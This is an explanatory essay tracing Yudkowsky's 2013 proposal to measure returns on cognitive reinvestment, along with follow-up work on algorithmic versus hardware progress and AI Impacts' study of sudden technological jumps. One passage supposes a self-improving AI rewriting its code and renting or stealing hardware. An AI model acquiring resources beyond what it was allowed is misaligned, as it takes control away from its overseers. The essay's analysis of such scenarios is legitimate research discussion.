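# Measuring the returns on cognitive reinvestment: the research programme proposed in 2013 and what became of it

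## What was asked in 2013

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical chain of events in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which designs a better one in turn, until machine ability is far beyond human ability. The name comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, which most writers cite by its copyright date of 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Good argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell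 them how to keep it under control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, reports that Good had already described the mechanism in 1959.

Good's argument leaves open how much better each machine is than the one that designed it. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, even an endless chain of improvements adds up to no more than twice the first.

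Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, set out to turn that gap into a research problem. He wrote the 93-page report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which presented it in *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* as one of the open problems in its research programme. He called the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional problem-solving ability results when existing ability goes into better hardware, better algorithms or better minds. According to him, economists had modelled general speed-ups of growth, but nobody had formally modelled minds that build smarter minds. He used "microeconomics" in the title because it studies agents that seek the best return on what they invest, and he expected a self-improving AI to behave that way.

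He asked how fast an agent could improve if it tried its hardest and faced only the obstacles already present in the world. He set aside the possibilities that governments might forbid such a process or that a designer might build an AI that prefers to improve slowly. He also did not think the inquiry had to wait for a definition of intelligence. His own was "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to reach hard-to-reach goals in many fields with little computation, but he regarded any definition as part of an answer.

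### The factor k

Yudkowsky borrowed his central number, the multiplication factor k, from nuclear engineering. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round. At k = 0.5, a burst of 100 neutrons leads to 50, then 25, and the total over all rounds never passes 200. At k = 1.1, the same burst leads to 110, then 121, and about 259 in the tenth round.

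The time between steps matters as much as the multiplication factor, k. The first pile to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the pile would have doubled its output every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium does not look for ways around an obstacle and an AI might. He used the pile to illustrate two variables, which are how much new ability a unit of ability yields and how long the system waits before it can use the gain. The wait would be years for an AI that needs a new chip factory,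 but there may be almost none for an AI that rewrites its own code.

He then sketched three outcomes. In the intelligence fizzle, k is below 1. The argument for this outcome is that most interesting problems have exponentially many candidate solutions, so a steady gain in performance requires exponentially more computation. An AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains roughly log(w), and reinvesting that gain hardly changes the result. If w is 100, the gain is 4.605 (using natural logarithms), then 4.650 after one reinvestment and 4.651 after a second. Engineers might still build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but with the easy discoveries gone, millions of such machines would accomplish only logarithmically more than one. People would stay cheaper than machines for most skilled thinking, and life would go on much as before.

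Intelligence combustion is the case of k slightly above 1. The world economy has behaved this way for decades, as people reinvest the gains from discovery and output grows at a roughly steady exponential rate. AI workers would raise that rate but leave the process otherwise unchanged, and no single AI would contribute more than a small fraction of total progress. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Hanson forecast an economy that doubles in between a month and a year, compared with roughly fifteen years at the time.

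In the intelligence explosion proper, k is well above 1 and the cycle is short. So far, people have not been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computing to enlarge or redesign their own brains, but an AI could use its gains to improve itself. It might rewrite its software, or rent or steal more hardware, and so become able to solve problems such as predicting the structure of proteins, which was unsolved in 2013. Solving such problems would let it build new technology without human factories. Yudkowsky held this view himself. He described the three cases as points on a spectrum that combines several independent variables into one.

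### Returns and the shape of growth

Returns here means how much ability a given cumulative investment of research time or computation produces. Growth over calendar time is a different curve, and reinvestment connects the two. For example, a research system might start with an ability of 1 and ten units of accumulated work, and each year do an amount of work equal to its ability.

If the returns are logarithmic, so that ability equals the base-10 logarithm of the accumulated work, the system needs 100 units of work to reach ability 2 and 1,000 units to reach ability 3. Although it works faster as its ability grows, it takes about 55 years to reach 2 and about 340 more to reach 3. This is a better outcome than the fizzle, because work keeps accumulating, but progress still becomes very slow.

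With linear returns, ability is always one tenth of the accumulated work, so that work grows by 10 per cent a year and doubles about every seven years, indefinitely. Yudkowsky interpreted the record of the world economy this way, as exponential growth produced by linear returns on reinvested work.

Exponential returns produce growth that is faster than exponential. Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, which he took to be a doubling of computing power every eighteen months. If human researchers of constant speed achieve that, and the researchers then run on the computers they design, the first doubling takes eighteen months, the next takes nine because the researchers now think twice as fast, the one after that takes four and a half, and the whole infinite series takes 36 months. This growth is hyperbolic, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. In continuous form, let y be the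 thinking time the researchers have accumulated, in suitable units. Their speed is e^y, so dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −log(c − t) and a speed of 1/(c − t), where the constant c is the date at which the speed becomes infinite. Yudkowsky did not take this date literally, since physical limits would intervene. He concluded only that chip design should go faster once its designers can run on faster chips.

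### What he wanted measured

An agent with spare cognitive ability can use it to buy more computing power, write better algorithms, or make the minds that do the work larger, faster or more numerous. Yudkowsky wanted a separate returns curve for each. He began with existing historical evidence, and the table sorts some of it by the kind of return it concerns. Elo is a rating system for chess players in which a fixed gap in points corresponds to fixed odds of winning.

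| Kind of return | Process | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A chess program with unchanged algorithms | Exponentially more computing power | Linear gains in search depth and, it seems, in Elo |
| Hardware | Intel's processors | Exponentially growing research hours and money | Exponentially growing speed, with a shorter doubling time than the spending |
| Software | Chess programs from Deep Blue to Deep Rybka 3 | Programmers' work on algorithms | About 500 more Elo points on about a fifth of the arithmetic speed |
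| Cognition (number of minds) | Science as a whole | Many more scientists, and papers that double in number about every 27 years | On his reading, roughly constant progress per year |
| Several at once | The world economy | Exponentially growing investment | Exponentially growing output, faster than population |

Yudkowsky listed others, among them the evolution of human ancestors, whose brains seemed to him to have improved without exponentially more time. The evidence for the entries varies in quality. Deep Rybka's rating of 3,202 is based on 1,251 tournament-level games and has an error of about 23 points, while Deep Blue's 2,700 is a round figure. The entry on science is based largely on Yudkowsky's impression that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, and he admitted that he knew only a handful of fields from the inside.

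The entries also conflict, and he thought this was the useful part. No single law of returns covers them all, so it makes no sense to extrapolate from the entry that most resembles self-improving AI. Each entry is true of a different region of one function with many inputs.

He expected less from hardware than many writers did. He thought a growing AI would spread onto existing machines before waiting for new ones, because the best investment is the one with the highest rate of return per unit of time. A project that multiplies ability a hundredfold in a year is worse than one that adds a tenth of a per cent every hour, since the hourly gain compounds to more than six-thousandfold over the year. Computing power and better algorithms also make each other more valuable, so he thought there was no fixed amount of hardware at which AI would arrive.

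He expected software to matter most, and he informally ranked the quantity of minds below their size and speed, and all three below their quality. He conceded that the evidence on brain size was thin. Among people, brain size correlates with measured intelligence at about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or disease could account for some of that.

Yudkowsky treats speed as the capacity for events to happen one after another. No number of people could have invented the jet engine and the metallurgy behind it in a single afternoon. Neurons allow about a hundred successive steps a second, whereas a processor of 2013 could run about a billion. One objection is that fast thought is of little use to someone who has to wait for an experiment. This applies to particle physics and astronomy, where researchers schedule every minute on their instruments. Yudkowsky answered by pointing to laboratories that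 go dark at night so that the staff can sleep, which suggests that in most fields the thinking is the slow part. But that observation covers only human researchers working at human speed. If thinking became a thousand times faster, the instruments would become the slow part nearly everywhere. He recognised this when he allowed that making new sensors and tools might play the role of Fermi's delayed neutrons.

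Yudkowsky's one memorable example of the returns on adding more minds was a chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a World Team. More than fifty thousand people took part at least once, and about five thousand voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members would have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and sixty-two moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's public discussions, and conceded that this weakens the case substantially. More broadly, science gains little from additional scientists, and the forecast for AI depends on why. If problems get harder as fields mature, or if discoveries have to come in sequence, then a large population of AI researchers would be limited in the same way. If the cause is careerism, funding committees and the years it takes to train each person, AIs that can copy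 one another's skills would avoid it. Yudkowsky favoured the second explanation, but noted that the sociology of science was not his field.

### Causal models and the outside view

Yudkowsky wanted microfoundations, the economists' term for models of the causes beneath a trend. He traced the point to a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose chart extended Moore's law past the date when a cheap computer would equal a billion human brains. The chart treated the doubling as a function of time, but Yudkowsky thought it depended on the engineers, so the trend would hold only as long as they stayed the same. The economist Robert Lucas had made the same complaint in 1976 about the Phillips curve, a historical trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The trade-off appeared while the Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation and shifted once the Fed stopped, because employers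 and workers changed their expectations.

Hanson argued the opposing case, which he called the outside view, in blog posts and in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. The term comes from psychology. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine the errands, and the more detail they imagine, the more optimistic and less accurate they become. Reasoning from hidden quantities, such as the "difficulty" of chip design or the stock of "knowledge", is prone to the same error because nobody can measure them. Many pairs of curves for difficulty and knowledge would reproduce the past record of Moore's law and then diverge. Hanson's rule was to use only abstractions that had already proved useful in familiar cases. From a short list of earlier jumps in the rate of growth (animal brains, humans, farming, industry),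 he inferred that another was perhaps due, with a doubling time of a week to a month. He expected people to argue that the next jump would be an exception, as they had argued that the old rules did not apply to the dotcom boom.

Yudkowsky had two replies. The first was that the outside view beats the inside view when the new case resembles the old ones, but here its users could not agree on which old cases to use. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and a commenter in an online discussion chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true. The second was that minds running a million times faster than ours, which physics seems to allow, would experience as much time in about 21 hours as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing, so it is hard to believe that they would need eighteen calendar months for their next generation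 of chips.

That extreme case refutes the calendar version of Moore's law but does much less to support an explosion. Yudkowsky also argued that any difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would imply, falsely, that human engineers should have made only sub-exponential progress, unless the curve happened to bend upward just as AIs took over. Yet the eighteen-month example assumes a constant supply of researchers, and he himself listed Intel as having kept its pace with exponentially growing research hours. If each doubling takes more work than the last, the added difficulty offsets part of the gain from faster researchers, and whether the rest compounds depends on a ratio that the 2013 report does not estimate. Hanson's reservation applies to Yudkowsky's programme here, because a causal model is only as good as the measurements of its hidden quantities. Yudkowsky granted that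 complicated models are hard to fit to scarce data.

### The three steps

His proposal for getting from argument to measurement had three steps. In Step One, the researcher takes one participant at a time and writes that person's position as a set of growth curves, which are functions from cumulative investment to output. The curves must be exact enough that anyone can calculate their consequences without further argument. The researcher then states which historical observations rule out which curves, and what the position assumes about how regular the curves are and how they constrain one another. This step can expose an absurd assumption but cannot determine who is right.

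Step Two would put the separate positions into one common model built from interchangeable parts. Its main product would be a large table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and which historical facts are hard to reconcile with each.

In Step Three, the researcher defines a range of models wide enough to contain something like the truth, gives simpler and more regular models more initial weight, and updates the weights on the historical record using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Sampling from the reweighted models gives a probability for any outcome of interest. Fitting only the single best curve to the data would imply more knowledge than anyone had. Yudkowsky thought the whole programme would be at least the size of a doctoral thesis and expected it to yield a handful of crude yes-or-no answers. He acknowledged a bias, since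 he already thought an intelligence explosion likely and would probably expect to find a mistake in any model that implied otherwise.

### The nine questions

He chose his questions by asking what new information would change, and how likely anyone was to obtain it. Those in the opening group affect policy directly, and he saw a reasonable chance of new information on them:

1. Could an AI less capable than a human being, but better placed to modify itself, set off the process? The answer determines how early to worry. Yudkowsky's guess was that the trigger needs much more than a compiler that optimises its own code and much less than a fast, many-copied von Neumann. He could not see how to find out, though he knew of no proof that one couldn't.
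2. How steep is the curve of self-improvement near human level? An AI might pass that level at full speed, or it might arrive there with the easy gains already spent, or human researchers might have pushed it there with little help from the AI itself. The difference decides whether the world has time to react.
3. Is early growth smooth or jerky? Smooth growth would make a promising but slow system less alarming. Fermi's uranium behaved continuously as a matter of physics, and even so was not smooth enough for comfort.

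On the next three he had already formed an opinion and wanted a formal argument that outsiders could check, or that would show him to be wrong:

4. Is human intelligence the limit of the possible? The novelist Greg Egan imagined a theorem to the effect that a mind at human level can already think anything thinkable. Yudkowsky doubted it, partly because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail.
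5. Does Good's argument hold, so that intelligence surges to something far beyond the human before it runs out of steam?
6. Is the process local or global? A local explosion happens inside one project that pulls away from the rest. In a global one, many AI projects trade improvements and rise together, much as China could grow at about 8 per cent a year against Australia's 3 by importing knowledge that others had produced. He leaned towards local, though the faster progress of chess programs after their authors began sharing code had moved him some way.

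The last group matters for policy, but he doubted that strong data would come:

7. How much time remains before ordinary progress in AI produces a system with general intelligence? Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had estimated the computing power of the brain at a hundred teraflops (10^14 arithmetic operations a second). Supercomputers reached that figure in 2008, ahead of his schedule, and human-level AI did not follow.
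8. How valuable are smarter researchers to an AI project, compared with a thousand times as much computing power?
9. What are the warning signs that a particular project is about to take off?

He would accept any of three conclusions about each of these. A claim might fail because every model that supports it contradicts the historical record or needs an unexplained kink in a curve. It might succeed because nearly every model that fits the record supports it. Or the analysis might show that the answer depends on quantities nobody can know. He counted that as a finding too, since people would then know to spread their probabilities widely and prepare for more than one outcome.

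## Progress in six kinds of algorithm

Yudkowsky expected the largest returns to come from software, and MIRI commissioned a survey of software progress in the same year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace, a visiting fellow at MIRI, compiled records of improvement in satisfiability solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulation, the factoring of large numbers, mixed integer programming and machine learning. MIRI wrote in *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released* (2013) that the survey was meant to shed light on "the question of intelligence explosion microeconomics".

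Grace reasoned that if the most capable minds are one day software, they will improve as quickly as their algorithms do, so she studied how algorithms had improved in the past. She wanted to know how fast progress is, whether it comes smoothly or in jumps, whether it slows down, and how much it depends on team size or on sharing ideas. If algorithms reliably took between six months and five years to double in quality, an intelligence explosion might take about that long too. She warned that this estimate might not hold, because machine researchers would probably be more productive than people and would attract far more investment.

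### Separating software from hardware

A 2013 program outperforms a 1980 one partly because programmers found better methods and partly because computers got faster. To isolate the gains from better methods, Grace estimated how much of the total improvement came from hardware and subtracted it. In chess, the result depends heavily on that estimate.

The best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. The share due to hardware depends on how many points a program gains from a faster computer alone. In the 1970s Ken Thompson tested this by having versions of his program Belle play each other at different search depths. Each extra level of depth added about 200 points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. A later estimate was that searching one level deeper requires a computer six times as fast. Six times is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling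 would add about 77 points. If speed doubles every eighteen months, hardware alone would add about 51 points a year, which would explain all of the observed progress without any improvement in software.

Grace found that implausible, and comparisons on equivalent hardware support her. Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, rates about 200 points below the later Rybka 4.1. She also estimated how much newer programs gain from faster hardware. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which publishes one of the main rating lists, moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. Grace subtracted what the extra cores and the new operating system should have added. That left 0 to 30 points for the doubling of speed, compared with chess programmers' rule of thumb of 60. At 30 points a doubling,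 hardware would supply 20 of the 50 points a year, and at 60 it would supply 40. Grace called the estimates very noisy and concluded that they were consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the gains.

The Swedish list also shows how easily the two causes can be confused. Nearly all its progress after 2007 came in a single jump at the end of 2008, when the association introduced its new computers and the program Deep Rybka 3 together. Two other lists jumped at about the same time on unchanged machines, so the program must account for much of the Swedish jump. In *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts, the research group that Grace went on to lead, later estimated that the jump was equal to four years of ordinary progress.

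Chess also let Grace check the effect of shared code, which had nudged Yudkowsky towards expecting a global explosion. Robert Houdart, who wrote Houdini, the top program of 2013, credited open-source programs with much of its strength. But in the ratings Grace found decades of steady progress, the 2008 jump and then almost no progress, so there was no general acceleration that sharing could explain.

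### The six domains

| Domain | What was measured | Pace | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solvers | Best solving times in the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011 | About 19 per cent less time a year on problems that recurred | Same machines in 2007 and 2009, different ones in 2011 |
| Chess | Elo rating of the best programs | About 50 points a year | Varied; share estimated at about half |
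| Go | Server ranks and handicap matches | About one stone a year | Varied; share estimated at about half |
| Physics simulation | Effective speed of simulations | Exponential growth | Share estimated at about half |
| Factoring | Digits in the largest number factored | About 5.5 digits a year | Varied; share unknown |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed of successive versions of one solver | Roughly doubled each year | Apparently one fixed machine |
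| Machine learning | Accuracy on speech, text and images | Diminishing gains in percentage terms, faster in some vision tasks | Share not estimated |

The satisfiability data are the most carefully collected. A satisfiability solver takes a logical formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. Competition organisers run many solvers on the same problems and publish all the running times. Grace compared the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that were used again two years later, giving each problem equal weight. The times fell by 13 per cent a year in the first interval and 36 per cent a year in the second. They fell by 24 per cent a year on problems that had taken over 100 seconds and by 9 per cent a year on those that had taken less than one second. Her summary gives a range of 5 to 15 per cent, which is lower than most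 of the figures in her tables.

Grace compared these results with a set of problems that the researcher João Marques-Silva had picked to show how far solvers had come. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. The hardware he used is unknown, and problems chosen after the fact are likely to be the ones that improved most, so she trusted competition results more than retrospective comparisons.

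The Go figures come largely from a public server where programmers could run their programs on any machine. Early ratings are guesses by people in the field. Grace used separate experiments with fixed programs to estimate that doubling the computing power adds about 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, enough to win 65 per cent of games against the same program at half the power. She also estimated that the gain shrinks as computing power increases.

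For physics, Grace relied on a 2004 American report that argued for more funding of large simulations, so its examples probably overstate the field's progress. In simulations of magnetic materials between 1970 and 1995, for example, faster computers contributed a factor of a thousand and better algorithms a factor of ten million. In factoring, the record rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222. Part of that progress came from using more processor time, since no rule limited how long record holders could compute, and the processor time behind a record grew about ten-thousandfold after 1990.

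Mixed integer programming finds the best plan when some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. One test ran versions of the commercial solver CPLEX released between 1991 and 2007 on 1,852 real problems, apparently all on one computer, which would mean that differences in speed came from the software. Grace noted, though, that the field had drawn attention because it had done well. Progress in related fields was less regular. For one class of linear programming problems, algorithms became 3,300 times faster in the years before 2004 but barely improved between 2004 and 2011.

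Machine learning fits the method worst, since its results are usually percentages. Programs that analyse the grammar of sentences improved only from 90 per cent accuracy in 1992 to 93.2 per cent in 2008, but a point gained above 90 per cent may matter more to a user than one gained at 30. In two studies of speech recognition, errors fell linearly while the training data grew exponentially. The exception was the ImageNet competition of 2012, in which Geoffrey Hinton's team cut the error in recognising objects to 15 per cent when everyone else was at 25. Grace quotes an email from Yann LeCun, who had developed the kind of neural network they used. He wrote that the method was old, and credited a very efficient implementation on graphics processors, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from hardware and how much from software.

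### The headline figure

Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms supplied roughly a third to a half of all progress. Most improvements were incremental, and progress was fairly smooth on a scale of years.

Grace's estimate that algorithmic progress has been 50 to 100 per cent as large as hardware progress is narrower than the spread in her data. If hardware doubles in speed every eighteen months, it makes two thirds of a doubling a year. In her conclusion, Grace says satisfiability solvers take about ten per cent less time each year, which is 0.15 of a doubling and less than a quarter of the hardware rate. Mixed integer programming, at one doubling a year, improves 50 per cent faster than hardware. For factoring and machine learning, the data do not separate the gains from hardware and algorithms. Her range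 is best read as a typical value from a handful of cases. A participant in the online discussion of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* thought that the choice of cases depended largely on which data were easiest to get, "so as to start under the streetlight". AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated the range "with low confidence" and without new data.

A more serious limit for Yudkowsky's purpose is that his curves relate investment to output, while Grace had mostly output over calendar time. She acknowledged this. Ideally she wanted to know how much improvement one year of an intelligent person's time produces, but even when a chess program has a single author, nobody knows how many hours he spent on it or how much he took from others. One of her few input figures is the US Defense Department's spending on biometrics, which doubled between 2007 and 2011 while face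 recognition was improving.

An algorithm's rate of progress doesn't show the returns on research effort unless the amount of effort is also known. Suppose a program doubled in efficiency every two years. If the same ten people did all the work, each doubling took the same effort and returns were exponential, so progress would be explosive if the program took over their job. If the number of people also doubled every two years, returns were linear, and the program would improve at a constant percentage rate. If the staff quadrupled every two years, efficiency grew only as the square root of effort, and the program would gain the same fixed amount each year, well short of an explosion. Researchers have since estimated the return on effort for one chess program, Stockfish.

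### Hanson on why the rates match

Robin Hanson read an early draft and thought the similar growth rates of hardware and algorithms needed explaining. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* (2013), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that huge, tightly coordinated companies make chips with vast economies of scale, while many small teams of specialists write algorithms and copy one another. He argued that such different processes should not grow at nearly the same unusual speed unless they share a cause.

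He considered four explanations. Both technologies are digital, which makes formal reasoning easier, but many digital technologies improve far more slowly. Both kinds of expert use software tools, but neither gives those tools much credit. Better algorithms might drive better chips, but that was not what he had heard from the industry. He preferred the reverse explanation, that people always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but lack the computing power to test them, so each generation of hardware lets them test more. A few days later he added a variant, that people may already know better algorithms with too much overhead to be worth using on small machines, and switch to them as machines grow.

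If this explanation is right, parallel algorithms should keep improving and serial ones should slow down, because chips had stopped getting much faster at doing one step after another but were still getting better at running many steps at once. It also implies that governments should fund hardware research ahead of algorithm research. And it leaves less room for self-improving software to make huge gains, because an AI that rewrote its own code on a fixed stock of computers would soon run out of ideas it had the computing power to test. This contradicts Yudkowsky's expectation that an AI could improve quickly without waiting for a chip factory.

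### Old chess programs on new computers

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of the variant. He wanted to split progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. A forecaster can use only the first to estimate what a massive investment in software research would achieve.

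He proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. In the first, the old program runs on the hardware of its day, and the experimenter reduces the new program's computing power until the two perform equally well. This measures improvement on the task the original programmers were working on. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter raises the old program's computing power until it catches up. This also counts whatever the new program gains from being built for large machines. He offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment.

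A forum user called hippke had already done part of this. In *Measuring hardware overhang* he ran the 2016 program Stockfish 8 at ever lower speeds and found that it matched the old champions on computers at most a little over ten years older than theirs. Its advantage shrank on very slow machines. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports the tests he ran for Christiano of old programs at modern speeds. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times the computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. He also slowed Stockfish 13 until it played at Stockfish 3's level, which meant cutting it from 10 million positions a move to 0.375 million, a factor of about 27, though he checked this with only ten games. The two factors are close, so there is little sign of adaptation over those eight years.

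The longer comparison gave a different result. In it, hippke matched Stockfish 13 against Rebel 6, a strong commercial program of the mid-1990s. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, a gap of about 941 Elo points. Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium, and hippke put its rating on the modern machine at 2,689, so about 200 times the computing power had added only 274 points. Stockfish 13 on the modern machine was 1,215 points above Rebel on the Pentium. He therefore attributed 23 per cent of the progress to computing power and 77 per cent to algorithms. He added that the split depends on the length of the period, because extra computing power helps a given program less and less.

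His figures also give a rough answer to Christiano's question. Stockfish 13 equalled the modernised Rebel while examining 20,000 positions a move, and the old Pentium let Rebel examine about 90,000. On the computing power of 1994, the new software alone would therefore have added at least 274 points. Faster hardware alone would also have added 274, so up to 667 of the 1,215 points, a little over half, came only from having both. This supports Hanson's variant over a quarter of a century, but the ratings come from separate lists. Stockfish 13 also contains a small neural network, and Christiano had wanted to leave out anything learned with more computing power than the old authors could have afforded.

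*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power (2022)* attributes 49 to 94 per cent of the progress in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration to computing power, mostly more than Grace's half. These figures may include software gains that came about because computers had become more powerful. If so, algorithms could still account for a large share of progress at any one level of hardware.

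### A wider sample

Many claims about progress in algorithms rested on a single favourable case. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, objected that the evidence came from linear solvers alone. For a fairer sample, they collected all 113 families of algorithms discussed in 57 computer science textbooks and traced improvements through 1,137 research papers. A family is a set of algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list.

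They counted a new algorithm as an improvement when its number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. For example, a simple sorting method needs on the order of n² steps for n items, and a better one needs about n log n. For a million items, the better method takes about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, a 50,000-fold reduction. They left out constant factors, but including them gave nearly the same results in the 65 per cent of algorithm families where they could reconstruct the actual number of steps.

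Just under half the families had improved little or not at all. At the other end, 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, because someone had found a way round an exponential number of steps. The comparison with hardware depends on the size of the problem:

| Size of problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18 per cent | 6 per cent |
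| One million | 30 per cent | 15 per cent |
| One billion | 43 per cent | 28 per cent |

The median algorithm family has improved faster than hardware only for problems of about a trillion items or more. People take on bigger problems when they have bigger computers, so part of the value of a better algorithm depends on hardware, much as it did in chess.

Grace's single ratio of software to hardware progress now looks like an average over algorithm families that differ by many orders of magnitude, so the coincidence that Hanson set out to explain may be due in good part to which six domains she had data for. Sherry and Thompson also found that algorithms improve in large, rare steps, with an average of only 1.44 improvements per family after the original, whereas Grace saw smooth curves. Both findings can be true, because her chess programs and solvers accumulate many small refinements, and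 Sherry and Thompson do not count a refinement that makes a program twice as fast at every problem size.

Their sample covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, so it leaves out chess programs and machine learning, the areas closest to AI. They also did not measure research effort. They did find that discovery had slowed since the 1970s, when researchers improved 34 per cent of the families then known. Because hardware grew enormously over the same decades, the slowdown counts against Hanson's idea that cheap computing brings new algorithms. It could also mean that some algorithms are already as good as mathematics allows, or that researchers have moved to approximate methods.

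### What became of MIRI's part

Yudkowsky had hoped that economists would take up his open problems, and MIRI set up a mailing list to discuss them, which he described as "intended-to-be-small-and-technical". MIRI admitted only technical discussants, who had to apply. Hanson saw Grace's draft on the list, but there appears to be no public record of what else its members discussed or how long it lasted.

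MIRI was already turning to other work. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, it decided early that year to concentrate on technical "Friendly AI" research, the mathematics of building a self-improving AI that keeps humane values. Yudkowsky had called the study of returns the first open problem in that field, but MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) classed it as strategic research, which MIRI now meant to do less of. The same review says that Yudkowsky's report had made Grace's possible, but that MIRI "had to commission" hers; nobody had taken up the problem unprompted. It also estimates that ten doctoral theses might be needed to shift the odds on one strategic question by a factor of two. For 2014, MIRI planned to stop running large strategic projects itself and to publish short descriptions of open questions, hoping that graduate students would choose them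 as thesis topics.

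## The search for sudden jumps in technological history

Grace's curves for six kinds of algorithm were fairly smooth on a scale of years, and she next investigated how common such smoothness is. In 2014 she and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts, a small research group housed at MIRI. According to the group, it grew out of an experimental project that used structured arguments to rank philanthropic causes and then turned to the risks from AI.

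Yudkowsky had asked whether early growth in an intelligence explosion would be smooth or jerky. AI Impacts asked the related question of whether AI performance would jump suddenly on its way to human level. People disagreed, and the group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains why the answer mattered. A jump would probably cause larger shifts of power and arrive sooner than people predicted. Researchers who expected one would do better to study preparation and warning signs than to extrapolate present trends. The group wanted a starting estimate based on other technologies, which it could then adjust using evidence specific to AI.

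*Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015) reported that AI Impacts was offering the public $50 to $500 for a good historical example of a sudden jump, and that part of the group's funding came from a grant from Elon Musk. At the time, the group listed two large jumps, nuclear weapons and the superconductors of the late 1980s.

The change of question made the research less informative about returns on cognitive reinvestment. Ships, bridges and bombs do not reinvest their gains in improving themselves, and AI Impacts plotted progress against time, as Grace had mostly done in 2013, rather than against investment.

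Suppose a machine improves by 5 per cent a year, then doubles its performance in a single year, which is about 14 years of ordinary progress. If its makers spent 14 times their usual research budget that year, each unit of effort produced as much proportional improvement as before, and the larger budget explains the whole jump. If they spent no more than usual, the jump came from a very good idea. A graph of the machine's performance would look the same in both cases. A history of jumps can therefore help show how much warning people get, but it doesn't directly measure the returns on effort.

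### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of December 2019. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions from a Facebook question, a Quora question, the bounty and a Google Images search for abrupt-looking graphs. For each one they pursued, they needed a metric with a usable record. There are usually many possible metrics. Someone interested in cotton gins, which remove the seeds from cotton, could measure pounds ginned per worker per day, the cost of ginning a dollar's worth of cotton, or injuries to workers. The researchers avoided metrics that anyone could contrive to contain a jump. Grace's example was the weekly delivery of seltzer to her street from one grocery shop, around the time her household discovered that it was the cheapest.

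For each new record, they worked out what the earlier trend would have led people to expect. They assumed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data were very clearly something else, and leaned towards the exponential in ambiguous cases. They used the average rate between two points rather than fitting a line through all the data. If two jumps came in a row, they generally treated this as the start of a new, faster trend.

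The size of a jump is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same progress, minus the years that actually passed. For example, the average speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing by ship rose from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, or 0.22 knots a year. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, averaging 106 knots. At 0.22 knots a year, ships would have needed 361 years to gain those 80 knots. About ten years had passed, so the jump is worth 351 years.

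That calculation assumes the ships' speed grew linearly. If it grew exponentially, it rose by about 1.3 per cent a year and would take about 111 years to quadruple. The same flight was then roughly 101 years ahead of that trend.

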